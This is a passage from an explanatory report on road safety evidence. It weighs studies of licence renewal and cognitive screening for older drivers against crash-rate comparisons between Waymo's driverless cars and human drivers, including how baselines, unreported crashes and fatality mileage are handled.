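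Hamann and colleagues concluded that looser licence rules were associated with more crashes and injuries among older drivers. The table also shows their results for middle-aged drivers, which make this conclusion less certain. A rate ratio above 1 means more crashes or injuries under the looser rule.

| Comparison | Ages 40–54 | Ages 65–74 | Ages 75 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes, where in-person renewal is rarer than every other time | 1.15 | 1.08 | No data |
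| Crashes, after a state loosened its rules | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Driver injuries, after a state loosened its rules | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Driver injuries, allowing five years for the change to take effect | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.18 |

The 1.08 in the first row is statistically significant (interval 1.01 to 1.16). But the estimate for drivers aged 40 to 54 is higher, though less precise, and it's hard to see why not visiting the licensing office would make a 45-year-old crash more. Something else about those states probably raised crash rates at all ages. The same objection applies to the third row, where the oldest and youngest groups have the same ratio.

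The last row gives the best evidence of harm, because injuries rose among drivers aged 75 and over and hardly changed among the middle-aged. But the interval, 1.00 to 1.39, only just excludes a reduction, and the estimate rests on five states. Hamann and colleagues counted only injuries to the drivers themselves, not to passengers, pedestrians or people in other cars, so the study cannot show whether the older rules protected anyone else.

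A follow-up in the same 13 states, *Examination of driver license renewal policies and older driver crash and injury* (2026), found a larger effect in cities. Urban drivers aged 75 and over had a 30% higher crash rate (interval 14% to 49%) in states that had relaxed their rules than in states that had not. Perhaps city dwellers are more willing to let a licence lapse when renewing is a nuisance, because they have buses and nearby shops. If so, the stricter rules would have worked mainly by reducing the number of older people driving.

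### Australia's natural comparison

Australia has been a useful test because its states had very different licence rules for older drivers. *Some consequences of different older driver licensing procedures in Australia*, by Langford, Fitzharris and Newstead, compared death and serious injury crash rates across the states. Victoria was the only state with no age-based assessment, and its older drivers had the lowest crash rates, according to Siren and Haustein.

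A companion study compared drivers aged 80 and over in Melbourne, in Victoria, with those in Sydney, where drivers of that age had to pass a medical assessment and a road test. The Sydney drivers had more crashes per licence and per hour of driving. A later study by Langford's group looked at deaths of other road users in crashes with older drivers and again found no benefit from compulsory assessment.

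These comparisons make a large benefit from testing unlikely. If the tests had been removing many dangerous drivers, Sydney's remaining older drivers should have been unusually safe. The comparisons cannot show that testing makes roads more dangerous, because Sydney and Melbourne differ in more than their licence rules.

### Cognitive screening in Japan and Denmark

Japan has stricter licence rules for older drivers than most countries. Since June 2009, drivers aged 75 and over have had to take a short test of memory and awareness of time when they renew their licences every three years. At first, drivers who did badly had to see a doctor only if they then committed a traffic violation. In *Effect of a cognitive test at license renewal for older drivers*, Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara compared crashes per licensed driver among people aged 75 and over with the rate among people aged 70 to 74,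 who did not take the test. They found no clear improvement through 2016.

Injury rates did rise among some older pedestrians and cyclists, relative to those aged 70 to 74. In *Increased traffic injuries among older unprotected road users*, the same researchers divided the injury rate at 75 and over by the rate at 70 to 74 and looked for a change in the trend. Among women aged 75 to 84, the ratio began to rise when the test started and increased by 0.08 to 0.09 over three years. Among men aged 80 and over, it began to rise only in 2012 but increased more over the next four and a half years, by 0.22 at ages 80 to 84 and 0.33 at 85 and over.

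The late start among men weakens the link to the test, although all drivers had taken it by then. Injury rates were also falling in every age group, so part of the rise in the ratios may be due to rates falling faster among people in their early 70s. The proposed explanation is still plausible, because people who give up a car may walk or cycle more, and older people have little protection on a bicycle or a pedestrian crossing. Ichikawa and colleagues cite British research in which people aged 70 and over were more likely to die on a trip on foot than on one by car.

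In March 2017 Japan made the test much stricter. Anyone whose result suggests dementia must now see a doctor before renewing and can lose the licence if the doctor confirms it. Inada and colleagues (2023) estimated that drivers aged 75 and over had 3,670 fewer collisions by the end of 2019 than expected from earlier trends (interval 2,104 to 5,125). According to The Hospitalist, they also estimated 959 more injuries among older pedestrians and cyclists, but the interval was 24 to 1,834, so the true increase could have been close to zero.

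Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, because a collision may injure nobody or several people. Crashes fell among men but not women. Masao Ichikawa, the study's senior author, thought men had probably been surrendering their licences and driving less. He called the policy "something of a two-edged sword" in the University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety*. Anu Siren, a gerontologist who had studied Denmark's screening, objected that the study could not show that the rule had removed unfit drivers, because it divided collisions by population.

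Denmark added a cognitive test to its medical check for older drivers in 2006. Siren and Meng (2012), in *Cognitive screening older drivers does not produce safety benefits*, compared fatal crashes before and after the change. The number of older drivers involved in these crashes did not change significantly, but more older pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users died. Deaths among younger unprotected road users did not rise, which makes a general decline in road safety a less likely cause. This was a simple before-and-after count in a small country, so it deserves less weight than the Japanese work.

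### Do the rules remove unsafe drivers or discourage safe ones?

A licence rule can reduce crashes by catching dangerous drivers or by leading both safe and unsafe drivers to give up driving. These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 older drivers are unsafe, and that all 100,000 take a test that flags 80% of the unsafe drivers (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of the safe ones (its specificity).

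| Drivers | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Safe | 19,000 | 76,000 | 95,000 |
| All | 23,000 | 77,000 | 100,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 23,000 flagged drivers, about 17%, are unsafe. Although the test is reasonably accurate, most of the drivers it flags are safe because safe drivers far outnumber unsafe ones.

Suppose also that unsafe drivers have six crashes a year per 100 drivers and safe ones have two, and that everyone the test flags stops driving. Crashes fall from 2,200 a year to 1,580, a 28% drop in the rate for the whole population of that age. But 380 of the 620 crashes prevented would have involved safe drivers. Among those still driving, the rate falls only from 2.20 to 2.05 crashes per 100 drivers, or 7%.

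Crashes per licensed driver are therefore a better sign of whether a rule selects the right people. Japan's 2009 test did not noticeably lower that rate, and Sydney's drivers had a higher rate than Melbourne's. The American evidence for in-person renewal and the Japanese estimate for 2017 are both based on rates per head of population, so those results could occur even if the rules mostly make people stop driving.

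In Florida, some older drivers gave up their licences without applying to renew them, and others applied and failed. Of the drivers aged 80 and over who tried to renew under the new rule, 93% succeeded. Many of those who first failed the vision test got treatment and then passed, so the rule also improved some people's eyesight. Out of every 100 eligible drivers, about 20 let their licences go without applying and about five applied and failed. Some of the 20 had surely stopped driving already or knew that they could not see well enough, but nobody has measured how many were safe drivers.

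Siren and Haustein describe an Australian study by Ross and colleagues (2011), which found that older people in states with compulsory medical tests were 1.5 to 2.2 times as likely to say they didn't drive as those in states without the tests. Yet about the same share of older drivers had poor eyesight or cognitive problems in both groups of states. If the tests had been screening out impaired drivers, that share should have been lower where they were compulsory. Several European studies also found that older drivers, particularly women, stop driving while still fit to drive when licence renewal becomes demanding.

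Licensing staff do catch some impaired people. A 2009 study in Missouri found that they had made 27% of the referrals for medical review, most often because someone had trouble walking, seemed confused or looked frail. A clerk can notice these things in a few minutes, which may be how in-person renewal removes the right drivers when it does. But clerks probably don't account for most of the effect, since Florida's figures suggest that far more people give up their licences before anyone has looked at them.

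### What stopping costs

People who give up driving tend to do worse afterwards. Chihuri and colleagues (2016) pooled five studies and found that former drivers had 1.91 times the odds of depressive symptoms. Other studies in their review linked driving cessation to declines in physical and mental abilities, less social contact, and higher risks of entering a care home and of dying.

Hirai, Ichikawa and colleagues (2020), in *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults*, followed 2,844 people aged 65 and over who drove in 2006 or 2007. By 2010, 140 of them had stopped. Over the next six years, former drivers qualified for publicly insured long-term care or died at a rate of 101 per 1,000 a year, compared with 38 per 1,000 for people who still drove.

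Much of that gap reflects differences between people who stop driving and those who continue. The former drivers were three and a half years older on average, and 36% of them had poor physical function, compared with 16% of current drivers. Hirai and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 2.73 before adjustment and 2.09 (interval 1.35 to 3.24) after adjusting for age, health, mood and daily activities. A hazard ratio is a rate ratio that takes account of when each event happened. Better measures of illness might have lowered it further. The researchers left out anyone who qualified for care within a year of the 2010 survey, which removed some people who stopped driving because they were about to become disabled.

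Having another way to get around may help, but the evidence is weak. The hazard ratio was 1.69 for former drivers who used public transport or bicycles and 2.16 for those who relied on lifts, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A direct test of whether these alternatives softened the effect of stopping found no significant result. People well enough to cycle were also probably healthier to begin with.

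Neither study shows what happens to someone who stops driving because of a licence rule. A person who quits voluntarily may have prepared for it, while one who fails a test may have to stop suddenly. In rural America, where Hamann and colleagues note that buses and ride services may not exist, older people who lose their licences could lose nearly all independent travel. Even if stopping causes only a fraction of the measured harm, a rule that makes several safe drivers give up for each unsafe one has to prevent many crashes to be justified.

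### Age limits or individual assessment

The case against age limits is that age is a poor guide to how any one person drives. Matthew Rizzo, a neurologist who led the American Academy of Neurology's 2010 guidelines on dementia and driving, told The Hospitalist that the large effects come from cognitive and visual decline, which is only "somewhat correlated with age, but with huge variance". The guidelines advise against screening by age and recommend careful evaluation of people who already have a diagnosis.

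Siren and Haustein also argue on ethical grounds that a government needs clear evidence of an overall benefit before it imposes a rule likely to make people stop driving early, because losing a licence can damage a person's health and safety. They think no such evidence exists, though their review includes some positive findings for in-person renewal and vision tests in the United States. They are also more confident than the evidence allows that low-mileage bias explains older drivers' higher crash rates.

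Per mile, drivers in their early 20s are more dangerous to people outside their cars than drivers aged 85 and over, yet nobody proposes a medical every two years for 22-year-olds. The argument for treating the two groups differently is that young drivers will improve with experience, while an 85-year-old's eyesight or memory can worsen a great deal between renewals. That justifies checking older drivers, but it doesn't show that the available checks work.

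The practical case for an age rule is that it is cheap to apply and covers drivers whom nobody would report. Hamann and colleagues note that in Iowa most referrals for individual assessment come from licensing examinations and crashes, and few come from doctors or relatives. A system that relies on referrals may therefore act only after a crash. Family doctors are in an awkward position, because patients who fear losing their licence may stop mentioning memory lapses. Hamann and colleagues favour licensing by fitness to drive, but concede that there is no widely accepted standard for measuring how well an older person drives.

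Referral makes a mediocre test more useful. If 30% of referred drivers are unsafe (again an invented figure), 63% of those flagged by the test in the earlier example would be unsafe, up from 17%. In-person renewal has the same benefit when staff send only the worrying cases for further tests.

Public opinion can push governments the other way. *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes* reports that 80% of respondents to a 2019 survey by Japan's National Police Agency wanted licensing for older drivers revised further. Since 2022, Japan has required a road test from drivers aged 75 and over who committed certain violations in the previous three years. Selecting drivers by their record as well as their age seems a better use of road tests than testing everyone who reaches a certain age.

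### Restricted licences

A licensing office can also let someone keep driving with restrictions, such as only in daylight, near home or on local roads. These restrictions work much like a driverless car's operating domain. They suit a person who struggles with glare at night or gets confused on unfamiliar routes, and who mainly needs to reach the shops and the doctor.

Siren and Haustein describe a Canadian study in which drivers with restricted licences were 87% less likely to cause a crash than unrestricted drivers, after adjustment for age and sex. The restricted drivers also kept their licences longer. In New South Wales, drivers aged 85 and over with modified licences had an 18% lower crash rate than those of the same age with full licences, according to Transport for NSW.

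Such different figures suggest that the restriction explains only part of the gap. People with restricted licences probably drive fewer miles, and many may be cautious people who would have avoided driving in the dark anyway. After New South Wales reformed its system in 2008, the share of drivers aged 85 and over with modified licences grew from 2% to 11%, but Transport for NSW found no change in older drivers' crash rate that it could link to the reforms.

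Restricting a licence to local roads keeps an older driver away from high speeds, but also from freeways, which are safer, and it still exposes them to intersections, where older drivers have the most trouble. A limit on distance or night driving avoids that problem. Restrictions may be worth having even if they prevent few crashes, because they give licensing staff an option between full approval and refusal. In Iowa, drivers referred by licensing officials were more likely to get restrictions, while those referred by police or doctors were more likely to lose their licences, according to the University of Iowa Injury Prevention Research Center (2025).

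### The rules now changing

Illinois, long the main American example of compulsory road tests, raised the age for the test from 79 to 87 on 1 July 2026 under its Road Safety and Fairness Act. Drivers aged 79 to 86 still have to renew in person and take a vision test, and close relatives can now report a driver whose health worries them. The change fits the evidence fairly well, since it keeps in-person renewal, which has some support, and drops the road test for most of the people who had to take it.

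New Zealand has gone further in the same direction. It abolished its compulsory road test at 80 in December 2006, according to the NSW Parliament's *older drivers a review of licensing requirements*, but kept a medical certificate. In September 2026 it moved to end routine cognitive screening as well. Keall and Frith (2004) found that each failure on the old road test before a driver passed was associated with a 33% higher crash risk, so the test did identify somewhat riskier drivers. That does not show that it prevented many crashes, and the Japanese and Danish results give little reason to think that routine cognitive tests prevented many either. Much now depends on whether doctors recognise which patients still need a cognitive test.

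Britain, by contrast, plans to add a requirement that older drivers take eye tests. Until now the licensing authority has relied on them to declare their own health problems. Britain thus resembles the American states where people could renew their licences without appearing in person. In those states, Tefft found that a vision test was associated with fewer fatal crashes, but only among drivers aged 85 and over, and Utah saw no benefit from testing at 65. British drivers in their 70s may benefit more from getting the right glasses than from having other drivers taken off the road.

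## What crash records show about driverless cars

Waymo is the only driverless car operator that publishes full mileage figures, so nearly everything known about how often driverless cars crash comes from its fleet. Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in every large comparison so far. The size of the difference depends on which crashes researchers count and which streets they use for the human baseline.

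### Counting the same crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators of automated cars to report their crashes. Until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact, and one operator reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold ($1,000 in California and Texas), and many don't report even those crashes. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that more than half of all crashes, and about a third of crashes with injuries, go unreported to police.

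This difference is big enough to reverse the result. The IIHS researchers' sample contains 372 crashes of Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat, or about 7.4 per million miles. People driving in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. On the raw counts, Waymo's cars crashed 83% more often than people. After the researchers removed the crashes that a person would not have reported, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people.

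Reading every crash report and discarding the trivial ones takes a lot of work and judgement. Researchers can instead add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human crash rate, or count only crashes severe enough that few go unreported, such as those that set off an airbag. Waymo uses both methods.

The units have to match too. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crash involvements. Waymo points out that in 2022 US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts crashed vehicles, so a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look over 70% worse if its rate were compared with the 1.9 figure.

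### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all operators. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors filed its own copy of every report from its subsidiary Cruise. Removing the duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

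The three researchers then read the operator's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its sides. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, including 64 in driverless operation.

The researchers based the human baseline on police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

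| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

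The Austin result is based on too few crashes to mean much. Waymo had two, and people driving the same distance there would have had 1.9. The mix of cities hardly affects the overall figure. Waymo did over half its driving in Phoenix, where people crash most per mile, but weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives 67% fewer crashes instead of 68%.

The weakest point is the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would report. At the overall human rate, people would have had about 203 crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo would have done no better than that only if the researchers were wrong to exclude at least 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they left out. Across all operators, the reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If the same share applies to Waymo and all of those crashes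 should have been counted, Waymo still had about 44% fewer crashes than people would have had over the same distance.

For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%. It rests on only 14 Waymo crashes, none of them fatal.

### Waymo's own figures

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on the same streets, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Its rates imply about 182 crashes with injuries, compared with 1,023 for human drivers, and about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58.

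To allow for unreported crashes, Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes is 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may slightly understate its cars' advantage.

The human baseline for San Francisco matters more. Waymo weights its baseline towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the two baselines are nearly the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles but far apart in San Francisco.

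| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, from Waymo's baseline | Human injury crashes per million miles, from IIHS's baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

Waymo's approach is better in principle. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city of San Francisco during the IIHS study, so the 35% reduction that IIHS found is probably too small. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 injury crashes that Waymo would expect from human drivers, so the headline figure depends heavily on one city's baseline. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco lowers the overall reduction from 82% to 71%, or to 57% if the correction for unreported crashes is also removed. The 57% figure is a harsh test because it compares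 every injury alleged after a Waymo crash with only those human injury crashes that were reported to police.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, counted liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re collaborated on the study. Compared with human drivers in general, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. People claim against the party they think is liable, so claims are also a rough guide to blame, which crash involvement rates don't measure.

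The study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers. The two sets of figures imply that people in newer cars had roughly a seventh fewer property claims than drivers in general, and a fifth fewer injury claims. Koopman and Widen were right that a modern car gives a driverless fleet an advantage, but this advantage explains only a small part of Waymo's lead.

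### Which crashes the cars avoid

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types. The largest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (interval 87% to 99%). No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo. Waymo's later figures, through June 2026, show the same pattern.

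| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact with another vehicle | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
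| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Driverless cars thus seem to do best at intersections, where older drivers have the most trouble.

Rear-end collisions improved least, and they account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, the other driver hits the Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report of one such crash, which the Waymo's software could have done little to prevent. The Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, early one morning in June 2026 when a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit it from behind. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

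A driverless car could still provoke such crashes by braking unexpectedly. If Waymo's cars often did this, other drivers should hit them from behind more often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that this happened 40% less often, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, but that estimate is based on two crashes.

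Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This method doesn't require mileage, so it can include operators that don't publish theirs, but it cannot show whether the cars crash more or less often than people do.

Jang used a language model to sort the operators' descriptions into crash types, and compared 828 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported ones. The share of driverless crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times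 another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers were equal.

The result for single-vehicle crashes is the firmer of the first two, because the language model tended to put too many driverless crashes in that category. The federal records have no field for checking the model's coding of turns. When Jang instead counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, the driverless share was still lower than the human share in most versions of the analysis, but not after adjusting for differences in driving conditions.

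### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

The IIHS study had too few crashes to show much about vulnerable road users. Besides the three crashes with cyclists, Waymo's driverless cars had one reportable crash with a pedestrian and one with a motorcyclist, and the intervals for all three groups run from a large reduction to a large increase. Across all operators, the automated car was the striking vehicle in three of 20 crashes with vulnerable road users, including people on scooters. Yet the researchers thought the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in three of the five crashes with cyclists across all operators, compared with 14% of crashes of all kinds.

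Waymo's longer record largely removes the doubt about cyclists. Human drivers would have had about 65 injury crashes with cyclists over the same distance, and Waymo had nine. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure would be about 44, and Waymo's count would be 80% lower. The comparison relies on Waymo's own crash reports and choice of baseline, and no outside group has yet repeated it at this mileage.

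### How many miles would show that fewer people die

Deaths are much harder to compare, because human drivers cause few deaths per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as people.

Suppose that the chance of a death in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. A clean record is convincing if cars no safer than people would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it, which gives:

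(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so F, the death rate per mile, is 0.0000000109. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and the natural logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In 2016 this seemed out of reach, since Google's project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that a driverless car was safe before its release. Waymo reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026 by running a taxi service rather than by testing alone. At several million miles a week, it must have passed 275 million in July.

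But the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any automated car in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Since then, at least one Waymo has been in a fatal crash, the Dallas crash of August 2026, which another car started. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in its five main areas through June 2026, so at most about three were fatal. That limit is uncertain because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it has not yet obtained the police report.

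The calculation also works for a record that includes deaths, but it requires more miles. The middle column below uses Kalra and Paddock's death rate for all US roads. That rate is a poor match for Waymo's record, which counts cars involved in fatal crashes on city streets. The last column therefore uses the IIHS data for such streets, where human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

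| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million (millions) | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 | 136 |
| 1 | 435 | 215 |
| 2 | 578 | 286 |
| 3 | 711 | 352 |

By the better-matched baseline, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's record would be good enough with one fatal crash, barely short with two, and clearly short with three. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

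Measuring the death rate of driverless cars takes far longer than showing that it is below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the company added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take over 40 years. A growing fleet would reach that total sooner, but safer cars would need even more miles because they would have fewer deaths to count.

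All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Waymo keeps updating its software and combines the miles from every version, so a clean record with an old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. In an email exchange quoted by Ladkin (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called Kalra and Paddock's paper dated and said that researchers had since explored the limits of such calculations. Another participant thought it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the evidence a company had before release. A company with good simulations and track tests would then need fewer miles, if outsiders could trust that earlier evidence.

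### What the record leaves out

Sceptics such as the transport writer David Zipper think it is too early to call driverless cars safer than human drivers. The uncertainty about deaths and several gaps in the data support this view.

Most of the evidence is about Waymo. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, but Teoh and colleagues could not compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because they had no comparable mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used the limited mileage data that Cruise and Waymo had given a California regulator, and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did. Waymo's good record is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars of the next company to apply for a permit will be.

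Waymo also supplies its own mileage and crash descriptions. Jang found signs that operators' wording can affect the results. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model classified only seven of them that way from the operators' descriptions. The IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of descriptions, some of them heavily redacted. Waymo replies that federal law requires it to report these crashes, and that anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis. Airbag deployments are also harder to obscure through wording than the severity of a minor collision, and Waymo's reduction in crashes with airbag deployments is just as large.

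Many driverless cars have nobody on board when they crash, as in 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes in the IIHS study. This lowers their injury count, because a human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be hurt. Jang estimated the effect using all operators' driverless crashes that met a severity threshold. Someone was hurt in 66% of comparable human crashes and 28% of driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when a passenger was on board. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash. They cannot explain why there were fewer crashes, or why airbags went off less often, since a Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

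Driverless cars also add traffic when they travel empty. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80% before it caused more crashes overall, an increase it considers unrealistic. This understates Waymo's case, because a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five times the distance it replaced before its own injury crashes outnumbered the ones it prevented.

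The data also cover a narrow range of driving conditions. None of the crash-rate comparisons with police data includes freeways, and none of Waymo's five main areas gets much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, which suggests that its cars drove much more on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes were in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, so its cars were not simply driving at easier times. Waymo matches its human baseline to location but not to time of day, because the human mileage data don't allow it.

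Whether to compare driverless cars with average drivers or competent ones also remains open. Even so, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Police data and insurance claims both support this, and it holds even under assumptions about the baseline that are unfavourable to Waymo. Sceptics have a much stronger case on deaths, freeways and other companies.

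Some critics object that there are cheaper ways to make roads safer, such as lower speeds and better street design. Waymo replies that cities can do both and that its cars are privately funded. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether officials should spend their limited time on driverless cars or on speed limits.

### Failures that a crash rate misses

Crash rates for driverless cars, like those for human drivers, leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. A person who speeds past a school every day and never hits anyone has a perfect crash record.

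In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes in the United States, opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In a table of crash rates, this counts as one pedestrian injury, and Waymo has 93% fewer of those than human drivers. That average cannot show whether the car was driving as carefully as it should have near a school.

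Waymo's cars have illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and the company recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the problem. These violations don't count toward the crash rate unless a car hits someone. Every car running the same software may make the same mistake, whereas a careless human driver is only one person.

Freeways have caused Waymo the most trouble with regulators. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after the cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The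 order covers both Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order applied only in California. Its cars had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California.

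Waymo's low crash rate did not address the department's concern, because the published comparisons cover only surface streets. People working in a closed lane have little protection from a car that drives into it, and a regulator that waited for crash data would not act until someone had been hit. Like a restricted licence for an older driver, California's order allows the cars on city streets and bars them only from the roads where they had shown a problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the faults. Waymo will then need more miles to show that its cars match human drivers on freeways than it needed on city streets, because people crash less often per mile on freeways.

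## Which human driver should be the standard

Nearly all crash comparisons for driverless cars use the average driver as the baseline, whom Goodall placed between drunk and sober. He estimated from the study of volunteers filmed in everyday driving that a competent driver, his "model" driver, would crash a third less often.

The study compared 905 crashes with 19,732 short samples of crash-free driving. The samples show how common each behaviour is, so a behaviour that turns up more often in crashes than in the samples is probably risky. A behaviour's odds ratio is the crash rate when it is present divided by the rate for model driving. For distraction, the odds ratio was 2.

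Goodall knew that model driving accounted for 12.3% of the crashes, but not what share of all driving it made up. He worked that out from distraction, which was present in 68.3% of the crashes and 51.93% of the samples:

2 = (0.683 ÷ 0.5193) ÷ (0.123 ÷ model driving's share)

Model driving was 18.7% of driving but only 12.3% of crashes. All driving is 100% of both, so its odds ratio relative to model driving is 0.187 ÷ 0.123, or about 1.5. Dividing the crash rate for all driving, 20.2 per million miles, by 1.5 gives about 13.5 for the model driver.

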